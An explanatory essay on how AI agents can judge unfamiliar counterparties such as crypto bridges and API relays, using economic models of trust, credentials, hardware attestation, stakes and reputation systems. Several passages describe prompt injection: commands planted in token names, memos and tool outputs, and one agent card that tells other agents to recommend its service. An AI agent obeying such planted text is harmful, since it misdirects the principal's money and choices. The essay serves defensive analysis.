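# How autonomous agents should judge the trustworthiness of unfamiliar intermediaries and counterparties

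## What is an agent deciding when it trusts a stranger?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling tools or making payments, with little human involvement at each step. Most of today's agents run on large language models. To finish a task, an agent often has to hand money, data or instructions to a party it has never dealt with, such as an online seller, a data provider, or a service that carries a payment from one network to another. Deciding when to do so is a problem of trust under uncertainty. Economists and sociologists worked out much of the structure of this problem decades ago, using examples such as used-car buyers and merchant bankers, and most of what they found also applies when the buyer is a machine.

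Suppose a company's agent needs to move money between two blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The agent holds $1,000 of USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, on a blockchain called Base, and a supplier wants the money on another called Arbitrum. The transfer requires a bridge, a service that releases or creates tokens on one blockchain when it receives a report of an event on another. The company has used one bridge for months without trouble. A second bridge, which neither the company nor the agent knows, offers the same transfer for $5 less.

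Agents with wallets already make this kind of choice. MetaMask's *Swap and bridge tokens*, instructions for a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can operate, uses the example of bridging 10 USDC from Base to Arbitrum. The agent fetches a quote, shows the user the route and output, and proceeds once the user confirms. It can rank routes by cost, speed, impact or output, and uses cost and speed by default. None of these criteria measures whether a bridge is honest or secure. Other services narrow the choice further. According to LI.FI's *Agent Integration*, a guide for developers, the company's routing service covers 27 bridges and 58 blockchains, and its simplest call returns a single best route with a transaction that LI.FI has composed for the agent's wallet to sign.

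### The parties, and why the agent cannot simply look

The company in the example is the agent's principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that bears the loss if things go wrong. The supplier is a counterparty, the other party to a deal. The bridge is an intermediary, which value passes through on the way to someone else.

A routing service is also an intermediary, but it mainly supplies advice. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished intermediaries who advise from those who guarantee. If the outcome is bad, an adviser loses credibility and a guarantor loses money. A routing service that recommends a bridge without promising to cover losses is an adviser, so the agent still has to work out how much to rely on its advice.

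A careful buyer would like to inspect the second bridge before paying, but with an online service that is often impossible. The operator may keep its code private, and even if the code is public, an outsider cannot see who holds the keys, how carefully they guard them, or what settings the servers are using. Even a clean inspection doesn't guarantee how the service will behave later, because the operator may be able to change the software an hour afterward.

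A stranger is harder to judge if it is itself an agent. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agent systems, points out that conventional access systems check a party once, when it logs in, and then leave its privileges fixed, while a language-model agent's behaviour shifts with whatever it reads later. The survey also proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given safety rule. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which has no general solution. The proof rules out only a universal test, so an auditor can still establish a good deal about a short program with a narrow job, but much less about a language model with access to the web.

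How much this matters depends on how much governance the agent and the stranger share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments on this basis. Inside one organisation, trust rests on provenance, since the organisation governs every agent. Where several organisations accept shared rules, trust depends on those rules. On the open internet, where nobody vouches for anybody, the report recommends that the agent treat an unknown counterparty as untrusted, and contain and verify each interaction.

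An agent that distrusts the second bridge may doubt its identity, its competence or its honesty. The service may be imitating a better-known one, it may be genuine but have careless staff who let a thief take the money, or its operator may be the thief. Evidence that settles one of these doubts may not settle the others. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, that signatures and wallet addresses do not show a party's capabilities, authority or operating policies. A competent party may also be dishonest. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in a general-purpose agent, uses an older division of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity because an agent can do good work while overstepping what its user authorised.

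### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Two information problems underlie these doubts. The first exists before the deal, when the seller knows how good the product is and the buyer does not. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses a simple model of the used-car market to show how much damage this can do.

Each owner in the model knows the quality of their own car, but buyers know only that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and one and a half times x to a buyer, so a sale at any price between those values would leave both sides better off. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. If the price drops to 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market, the average falls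 to 0.375, and a buyer again values the average car at less than its price. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof concluded from this that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it prevents as well as the money cheated buyers lose. The model also applies to the bridge. If customers cannot tell a well-guarded bridge from a careless one, they will not pay extra for the guarding, and the careless operator, who has lower costs, can undercut the careful one. The $5 discount is therefore evidence of carelessness, but only weak evidence, since a newcomer may also charge less because it is efficient or because its investors are paying for growth.

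The other problem is hidden conduct after the deal is made. A seller who was sound when the agent paid may cut corners afterward. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. An inspection before payment can reveal hidden quality, but to restrain hidden conduct the agent needs something that lasts until the deal is complete, such as monitoring or a penalty for cheating.

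*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sets out the usual classification of goods by how buyers can judge them. Buyers know the characteristics of ordinary goods, such as petrol, in advance. They can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them, and experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. With credence goods, buyers cannot judge the quality even after the purchase, typically because the seller is an expert who knows better than they do what they needed. Car repair is the standard example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or a turn of a screw.

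Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguished three ways to exploit such a buyer: supplying less than the problem requires, supplying more, and charging for work never done. They cite a survey for the US Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In their model, sellers stay honest if either the customer can verify which treatment the seller carried out (hence the folk advice to ask the mechanic for the old part) or the seller is liable for leaving the problem unsolved. This result assumes that customers are alike and in effect commit themselves to a seller once it has made a diagnosis. An anonymous service on the internet often offers neither safeguard. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, have since rebuilt this kind of market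 with language models as both buyers and sellers.

Much of what agents buy has a credence element. An API relay, for example, is a service that forwards an agent's requests to a model provider. An agent may pay the relay for an expensive model and not notice that the fluent text it gets back came from a cheap one. A bridge transfer looks more like an experience good, since the agent can see whether the money arrived. But how carefully the bridge guarded the money on the way is a credence quality, because a transfer that arrives safely looks the same whether the bridge was guarded well or badly.

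### The decision rule

Coleman's leading example of trust is a loan. One Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, so that an Amsterdam shipyard would release his vessel before the weekend. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract or paperwork. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and had a vaguer idea of what the shipowner's future business was worth. He described the decision as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity", which was whether the loan would work out.

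Coleman treated such a decision as a bet. Let G be the gain if the other party proves trustworthy, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability that it is trustworthy. Placing trust brings an expected gain when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Coleman wrote the condition in terms of odds, as p/(1 − p) > L/G. Rearranged, it gives a threshold for the probability itself:

p > L/(G + L)

For the unfamiliar bridge, G is the $5 saving over the known route and L is the $1,000 that a dishonest operator could keep. The threshold is 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%. The agent should therefore put the odds that the operator is honest at better than 200 to 1 before using the bridge, because a single theft wipes out the savings from 200 successful transfers. A $50 saving on the same transfer would lower the threshold to about 95.2%. With $5 to gain and only $10 at risk, it would be 66.7%.

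A bridge that is 99% likely to be honest falls short. If an agent used a hundred such bridges once each, it would on average save a total of $495 on the ninety-nine honest ones and lose $1,000 on the other, so it does better to decline all hundred. Ninety-nine of those decisions would be false refusals, meaning that the agent turned away an honest party. A false refusal can therefore be the right decision on the evidence, and we can learn little about an agent's judgement by counting its false refusals unless we also know the stakes.

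If the stranger's competence and identity are also in doubt, p must be the probability that the stranger is honest, competent and who it claims to be. If these doubts are independent, an agent that is 99.8% sure of each is only about 99.4% sure of all three, which is below the threshold.

It is hard to reach this level of confidence from experience alone. If a bridge failed at random on 0.5% of transfers, about one customer in twenty would still see 598 transfers in a row succeed. An agent relying on its own record would therefore need about 600 clean transfers to rule out a failure rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Even then, it would have learned little about an operator who behaves well on small sums and waits to cheat on a large one. Coleman noted that p is often the least known of the three quantities, and that the purpose of information is to move the estimate of p well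 above or below the threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula compares an unknown option with a safe one, but real alternatives also carry risks. If the known bridge fails once in a thousand transfers, the threshold for the newcomer drops to about 99.4%. A third route may be better than both, and the agent might also wait or ask its principal.

Checking also costs money. An agent that believes the second bridge is 99% likely to be honest would decline it without further evidence. A perfect check would let the agent collect the $5 in the 99% of cases where the bridge is honest, so the check is worth at most $4.95 on a single transfer. A $50 investigation makes sense only if the company expects to use the bridge many times and the findings stay true. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point experimentally, using language models that worked with a partner on arithmetic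 puzzles. The four most capable models learned to stop verifying a partner that had proved reliable, while the two smaller ones mostly did not. The paper argues that requiring agents to check everything as thoroughly as possible is not a safety policy. However, puzzles with one- and two-digit numbers differ greatly from a payment to a stranger, and the case for dropping checks is weaker when one lapse loses as much as 200 successes earn.

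Coleman's rule also assumes that the principal is indifferent to risk. A principal who owns $1,100 and has logarithmic utility, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, would have only $100 left after losing $1,000. For this principal, the threshold rises from 99.5% to about 99.8%, and the tolerable failure rate drops from one in 201 to roughly one in 530. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes capping what a party with a thin record may handle. This reduces the possible loss, but if the saving shrinks in proportion, the threshold under the basic rule stays the same.

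The last omission is that an agent stakes its principal's money, whereas the person placing Coleman's bet stakes his own. If the agent's designers reward it for finishing tasks cheaply and quickly, the $5 gain counts in its favour, but the $1,000 loss may not count at all. L has to be the principal's whole loss, including any leaked data and unpaid suppliers. Human employees who gamble with a firm's money face dismissal or a lawsuit. Reid and colleagues observe that such deterrents do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient, and conclude that some identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions.

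### What differs when the buyer is an AI agent

Because an agent acts quickly and repeatedly, it can misjudge a bridge and repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks, whereas a person would lose one transfer and probably find out before making the next. Mao and colleagues list the irreversibility of transactions among the features that distinguish financial agents from other uses of language models.

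An agent also receives the other party's text through the same channel as its instructions. The survey by Mao and colleagues lists places where a hostile party can plant commands, including news articles, token names, contract descriptions, transaction memos and messages from other agents. Shi and colleagues describe the same weakness in tools, whose descriptions and outputs shape what the agent believes about the world and therefore what it plans next. Advertising influences human shoppers too, but it does not usually replace what they set out to buy. The party an agent is assessing may be able to change the agent's estimate of p, or the task itself.

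If each of a thousand human buyers has a 1% chance of falling for a trick, about ten will fall for it, but a thousand copies of one model, given the same evidence, may nearly all fall for it or nearly all resist. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

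How alarming these figures are depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that this choice is partly arbitrary, because if some questions are harder than others, any set of competent answerers will tend to miss the same ones. The studies tested quiz answers and forecasts, and judgements about strangers may behave differently. Still, if an agent weighing the second bridge asks another model for a second opinion and the two agree, it should raise its estimate of p by less than it would if they were independent.

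## What kinds of evidence can a stranger offer?

The agent should use the unfamiliar bridge to save $5 only if it puts the odds that the bridge is honest above 200 to 1, so it needs evidence about the bridge itself. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the protocols agents use to find, instruct and pay one another, and sorts the grounds for trust in them into six kinds. Its examples include A2A, a Google standard that lets agents in different organisations work together; AP2, a payments standard from Google, PayPal and others; and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

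| Basis of trust | Example | What it establishes | What a cheat needs to fake it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (endorsed credential) | Website security certificate | An issuer vouched for a stated fact | A careless or corrupt issuer, or a stolen key | Whatever the issuer did not check, and conduct since |
| Claim (self-description) | A2A agent card | What the stranger says it offers | Almost nothing | Whether any of it is true |
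| Proof | Hardware attestation on Amazon's servers | Which program ran | A signing key from the hardware | Whether the program is safe or fair |
| Stake | Deposits by checkers under ERC-8004 | The stranger can lose money for cheating | Enough money to post the deposit | Cheating that nobody can prove, or that pays more than it costs |
| Reputation | Seller ratings in online shops | What past partners reported | False reports, or a spell of good behaviour | Conduct in the next deal |
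| Constraint | Spending caps in AP2 | The most the stranger can take | A way around the limit | Whether the stranger is honest |

Reputation depends on honest reports and on identities that last long enough for those reports to accumulate. Constraint is different because the agent's own side imposes it and the stranger offers nothing. Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust.

### Self-descriptions

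An A2A agent card is a file that an agent's operator publishes at a standard address on its website. It lists the agent's name, description and skills, partly in ordinary language, and a visiting agent reads it before deciding whether to hand over a task. Anyone with a domain name can publish one. The operator may sign the card, though the standard does not require it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature shows where the card came from and that nobody has altered it, but the claims in a correctly signed card can still be false.

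A scan of 36.1 million domains found only 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency service, and its description included an instruction for other agents to make the service their top recommendation. The reviewers read only the cards, so a benign label is no evidence of how a service behaves once it has the customer's data.

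Language models can screen cards, with mixed results. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 doubtful cards and wrongly flagged about 14 of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards, so an agent that relied on it would reject many honest services. Either model can catch manipulative wording, but both may miss a plain lie about what a service can do, because it may read just like a true description.

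### Endorsements

A stranger can offer a credential, which lets the verifier rely on somebody else's word instead of the stranger's. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes how digital credentials usually work. An issuer signs a statement about the holder, who stores it and presents it on request. The verifier looks up the issuer's public key in a registry, checks the signature, and checks that the issuer has not revoked the credential. In an example from *AgentDID* (2026), the signed statement records an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a test of planning and tool use.

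A cheat cannot forge a signed credential without the issuer's key, but the issuer may have checked very little before signing. The certificate behind a website's padlock symbol, for instance, shows that whoever runs the site controls the domain name. A thief who registers a name resembling that of a well-known bridge can get a valid certificate for it. The agent therefore needs evidence of how the site's operator has behaved, as well as the certificate's evidence of identity.

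Some issuers do promise to vouch for conduct. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested TRUSTe, the best-known of these at the time, which awarded privacy seals to websites. He compared its member list with data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically by signing up with single-use email addresses and installing the programs they offered. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's earlier summary, reports that in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore 39 to 1 without the seal and about 17.5 to 1 with it.

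Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. TRUSTe's requirements were lax, so untrustworthy sites could easily get its seal, and they were more likely than trustworthy ones to seek it. TRUSTe was also paid by the companies it certified, which gave it little reason to be strict. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it had found that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

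TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. This does not refute the study's comparison, because certified sites could still have been worse than sites that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, which overlap only partly with TRUSTe's privacy rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in the same data, as one would expect if a seal's value comes from its strictness.

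### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. Several companies now sell or propose an equivalent for software agents, called "know your agent". In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers lists four parts: establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do and for whom, keeping someone accountable for its actions, and monitoring its behaviour. Ayers heads Socure, which sells identity checks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. But he concedes that an agent's identity is only as reliable as the check on the person or organisation behind it.

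Several such schemes already exist. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced an open framework based on a donation from Vouched, an identity company. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes another project, which ties an agent to a domain name, a certificate and a public log of registrations. The project's specifications are still drafts, and its developers say that applications must set their own rules for what an identified agent may do.

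Much of this work helps businesses judge the agents that contact them. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established companies, Loosemore (2026) recommends that they check who sent an agent and what that person allowed, then apply their own limits in case the agent offers no evidence. An agent choosing a bridge needs to judge the business instead, and it may find nothing to check. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) notes that conventional finance requires identity checks before a party can trade, whereas software can operate a wallet on open blockchains without them.

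Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines against the needs of agents and rated only one, the related pair WIMSE and SPIFFE, ready for production. This pair authenticates a running program but does not guarantee what the program will do next. Otsuka and colleagues consider this a general limit, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats identity and reliability as separate claims that need separate documents. How to identify an agent also remains unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the question came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

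Identity does bear on conduct indirectly. If the agent's principal knows which company runs a bridge, the principal can complain, warn others or sue, and an operator who expects this has more reason to behave well. This benefit depends on a means of enforcement outside the credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that A2A provides none, because it cannot attach legal obligations to the person or company behind each agent.

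### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets an agent check which program an online service is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one on Amazon's servers. Their imagined customer is talking to an agent whose developer claims to filter every reply through a safety program, and wants to know whether the filter really ran. The procedure has four steps:

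1. The developer publishes the code of the filter and of the wrapper that passes messages through it. As this program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. This fingerprint is called the measurement.
2. When the customer sends a message, the program produces a reply and computes a second hash from the message and the reply together. This ties the evidence to that one exchange.
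3. The platform signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the developer cannot reach. A chain of certificates links the key to Amazon, or on some other systems to the chip's maker, such as Intel.
4. The customer checks the signature, works out what the measurement should be from the published code, and compares it with the one in the document. The customer then does the same for the hash of the message and reply.

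The researchers changed the filter's code, the signed document or the reply in 210 trials, and the check correctly failed every time. Producing the document took about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. Running the agent in the protected environment made it about a third slower and required a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of about $0.01.

A successful check shows which public program handled the reply, but not whether the program works well. In the same study, one of the filters caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and write replies that get past it. For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the technique as proof of safety. Similarly, if a bridge's published code lets the operator withdraw customers' deposits, attestation proves only that customers are using code that allows this.

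The protection also covers only the attested program. The filter in the experiment called outside language models, which the customer had to trust separately. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, found the same gap in agent systems generally. Tools, memory services and other agents may run outside the protected boundary, and no established framework yet covers the whole chain. An API relay could use attestation to show which program handles its customers' requests, but the model provider would still have to supply its own evidence.

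The customer must also trust the company at the top of the chain of certificates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake machine. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on how well the vendor built the hardware and whether the customer's list of approved measurements is up to date.

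Physical access is the most serious weakness for an agent dealing with strangers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, and could then sign reports for programs that had no protection. Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, consider such attacks outside what the technology is meant to stop, so customers have to trust whoever houses the machine. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how a root secret was extracted from an older AMD server chip using only software.

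Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, expects no hardware fix soon, because the physical attacks exploit how the processors encrypt memory. He proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for its unique chip number. A customer could then confirm in about five milliseconds that the machine belongs to, say, a well-guarded data centre. This is a sensible proposal, but it makes the hardware's proof depend on an endorsement again. If the stranger keeps the server in its own office, the agent has to trust the operator it was trying to check.

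Cryptography can protect some computations without a trusted chip. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of two leading methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which makes them too slow for conversation with a large model.

### Stakes

A stake is money that a party deposits and forfeits if someone shows that it cheated. It leaves the stranger free to cheat but changes whether cheating pays. Let G be the gain from cheating, S the stake, and q the chance that someone detects the cheating and the stranger actually forfeits the money. A stranger who cares only about money will be deterred if

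q × S > G, or equivalently S > G/q

If cheating brings in $10,000 and the chance of forfeiture is 50%, the stake must exceed $20,000 to deter it. At exactly $20,000, the expected loss equals the $10,000 gain, so the cheat would be indifferent. If the chance is only 5%, the stake must exceed $200,000. The formula assumes that the cheat keeps the proceeds even when caught. If it would have to return them, a smaller stake is enough.

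An agent should compare a stranger's stake with everything the stranger could take at once. If a bridge holds $10,000 for each of a hundred customers, its operator can steal $1 million. At a 50% chance of forfeiture, deterring that theft would take a stake of more than $2 million. A $25,000 stake would be far too small, though it may look ample to a customer with $10,000 at risk. The operator may not disclose the total it controls.

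Someone must also be able to prove the cheating. Under ERC-8004, checkers can rerun an agent's task and compare the results, which works if the task gives the same answer each time. It is much harder to prove that a relay's answer came from a cheaper model or that a bridge guarded its keys carelessly. If nobody can prove a kind of cheating, q is zero and no stake is large enough to deter it. Hu and Rong add that a stake does little against an attacker who is willing to lose money to do damage.

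A thief who breaks into a bridge forfeits nothing, because the stake belongs to the operator. Making the operator forfeit its stake after any theft gives it a reason to guard the keys carefully, but also punishes honest operators for accidents. Hu and Rong say this may discourage honest parties from taking part.

### What makes evidence informative

A stake works as evidence partly because it costs an honest operator less than a dishonest one. The honest operator gives up only the use of the money for a while, while the dishonest one expects to lose some of it. Economists call this a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a three-year guarantee on a used car, which a dealer who sells bad cars cannot afford to offer.

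In one model, an honest seller hopes for many deals with the same customer, while a dishonest one wants to cheat once and leave. A signal separates them if it costs more than the one-time gain from cheating but less than the honest seller expects to earn from being trusted. Suppose an honest seller earns $10 a deal and after each deal has a 95% chance of another. Its expected earnings are 10/(1 − 0.95), or $200. If a cheat could take $100 once, only the honest seller would profit from buying a $150 signal. A cheat would also profit from buying a $50 signal, and neither seller would buy one for $250.

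Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. The chance to send signals did not raise overall trust, and in some conditions it lowered it. They attribute this to the many players who behaved honestly even when cheating would have paid. If most strangers are honest anyway, costly signals may waste money.

Evidence can be informative even if an honest party produces it easily, as long as a dishonest party would find it much harder to produce. Edelman derived the same test for seals from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence: a seal should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. The ratio between those two rates determines how much the customer's confidence should change. If honest bridges are ten times as likely as dishonest ones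 to have a certain credential, seeing it multiplies the odds of honesty by ten.

Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that the second bridge is honest, or odds of 19 to 1. To get past 200 to 1, it needs evidence that honest bridges are at least 10.5 times as likely to produce as dishonest ones. Even if every honest bridge can produce the evidence, it is strong enough only if no more than about one in ten dishonest bridges can too. A domain certificate, a polished agent card and a valid signature on the card fall well short of this, since any dishonest operator with a website can have all three. Having all three doesn't help much more than having one, because a second piece of evidence moves the odds only if a cheat who managed to produce the first would still have trouble with the second.

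## How much does a good reputation prove?

A reputation system collects reports of past dealings and shows them to future partners. An agent may learn from the reports which strangers served earlier customers well, and a seller who knows that customers will report has a reason to keep serving them well.

The second effect works like a stake, except that the seller risks future income instead of a deposit. The seller in the earlier example earns $10 a deal and has a 95% chance of another deal after each one. If cheating ends the business, the seller loses an expected 19 further deals, worth $190. But a seller who can start again under a new name loses much less. If newcomers earn $8 a deal, the old name is worth only $2 a deal more than a new one, and abandoning it costs $38. If only half of cheated customers file a report, the expected loss falls to $19, and the seller profits from any theft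 worth more than that.

### What a good name was worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, compared sales under an established name with sales under new ones. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under an identity with a net feedback score above 2,000 and a single complaint. He opened seven new identities with no history and prepared 200 matched pairs of lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under the established name, and listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers would not see them side by side. He provided the same service under every name. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, which made it hard to separate the effect of a seller's reputation from the effect of skill at describing goods or answering questions.

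The researchers discarded two pairs because of a listing error. In the other 198, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity about 8.1% more, though the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to nearly 19%.

On a $13 lot, an 8.1% premium is about a dollar. A dealer who pocketed one $13 payment and reopened under a new name would lose money overall if the new name lowered the price of more than a dozen later lots. That is a real deterrent for someone who sells dozens of lots a week. The same premium would do little to deter a bridge operator who charges $5 to move $1,000. An 8% premium on the fee is 40 cents, so stealing one transfer would bring in as much as the premium on 2,500 honest ones.

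The experiment measured what buyers believed about new sellers, and their caution gained them nothing because the same dealer was using every name. Resnick and colleagues also report eBay sales from one day in February 1999, which can be used to check whether a seller's record predicts conduct. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive reports and no others, 21 of 2,948 sales (0.71%) led to a neutral or negative report. Among sellers with similar records but one earlier neutral or negative report, 7 of 280 sales (2.5%) did, a rate about three and a half times as high.

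Buyers did not seem to use this information. The researchers gave three of the new identities one or two complaints each and sold 35 more matched pairs. The complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, though with only 35 pairs, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. A software agent could at least read every comment, which few human shoppers do.

Clean records were also very common on eBay. Only 1% of buyers' reports on sellers were negative, but about half of buyers left no report. Buyers who complained risked a complaint in return, because each side rated the other. If unhappy buyers were half as likely to report as happy ones, a 1% complaint rate would mean that about 2% of sales went badly.

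False reports were easy to produce as well. eBay accepted reports only from the two parties to a completed auction, but the researchers used accounts with no history to buy lots from their own seller accounts. A seller could obtain praise in the same way and would get back the purchase price.

### Turning reports into a probability

To compare a record with the 99.5% threshold for the unfamiliar bridge, the agent has to convert it into a probability. The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, does this with a short formula. After r good reports and s bad ones, the probability that the next deal goes well is

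(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. It assumes at first that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the reports and averages the resulting distribution. A stranger with no reports scores 1/2, and one with nine good reports and no bad ones scores 10/11, or about 91%.

The exact threshold for the bridge is 1,000/1,005, or 200/201. A spotless record reaches it after 199 deals, where the agent only breaks even. Each bad report adds 200 to the number of good ones needed, so the bridge would need 399 good reports with one bad one and 599 with two.

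An agent relying on its own record needed about 600 clean transfers to rule out a failure rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence. The beta formula gives a lower number because it uses only the average estimate of the failure rate. Under the formula's assumptions, there is still a 37% chance after 199 clean deals that the true failure rate is above 0.5%.

A more favourable starting point makes little difference. If the agent begins with a belief worth 18 earlier good deals, which puts the bridge's estimated success rate at 95%, it still needs another 181 good deals. The assumption that deals are independent and all have the same success rate matters far more. It may be reasonable for a careless operator, whose mistakes come at random, but not for a thief, who can choose when to steal.

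Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the bridge is honest and wants odds of 200 to 1. If a dishonest operator would rob one customer in ten, 23 clean deals are enough. If it would rob one in a hundred, the agent needs 235. If it would behave perfectly until a large enough sum arrived, no number of small clean deals would help, because an honest operator would produce the same record.

A service's conduct can also change when it gets a new owner or new software. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up other agents' ratings of a tool or data source before using it, then post their own ratings with evidence. Cairn uses a version of the beta formula in which old reports gradually lose weight, and Chard tested it in simulations against lying and colluding raters. But fading also limits how high a score can go. If each new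 report reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the total weight could never exceed that of 100 new reports, and a perfect record could never score above 99.0%, so the bridge could not reach the threshold however long it behaved well.

### Weighing reports by who made them

The beta formula counts every report equally. EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reporters who have good standing themselves. It works in four steps:

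1. Each participant counts its good deals with every other participant and subtracts the bad ones. A negative total becomes zero.
2. Each participant divides these totals by their sum, so that the trust it places in others adds up to 1. Call the share that participant j places in participant k c(j,k).
3. Each participant k receives a score t(k), the sum over all j of t(j) × c(j,k). Trust from a participant with a high score therefore counts for more.
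4. The algorithm repeats the third step with the new scores until they stop changing.

Suppose an agent gives one reporter a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4. The first places half its trust in the bridge and the second places a tenth. The bridge's trust score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34. Praise from a thousand new accounts would not change this score as long as neither reporter trusts any of them.

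This protection depends on the weights the calculation starts with. If every account begins with equal weight, a thousand accounts that praise only one another keep all of theirs. The agent has to start from reporters it has independent reason to trust and give them some weight in every round. It also has to allow for a reporter that delivers good files but lies about its competitors. The resulting score is a share of the network's trust, so the agent cannot compare a score of 0.34 with a threshold of 99.5%.

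### Invented customers, new names and patience

Cheats have three well-known ways around a reputation system. One is to create Sybil identities, which look independent but are all controlled by one party. Under the beta formula, a bridge with no real customers would reach the threshold with one good report from each of 199 invented customers.

A seller can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. A seller with 10 good reports and 12 bad ones scores 46% under the beta formula, while a newcomer scores 50%, so the seller gains by starting again. In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued that when new names are easy to get, buyers must put newcomers at some disadvantage, or cheats could start again after every theft. This disadvantage also falls on honest newcomers. eBay marked new users with a sunglasses icon for their first 30 days.

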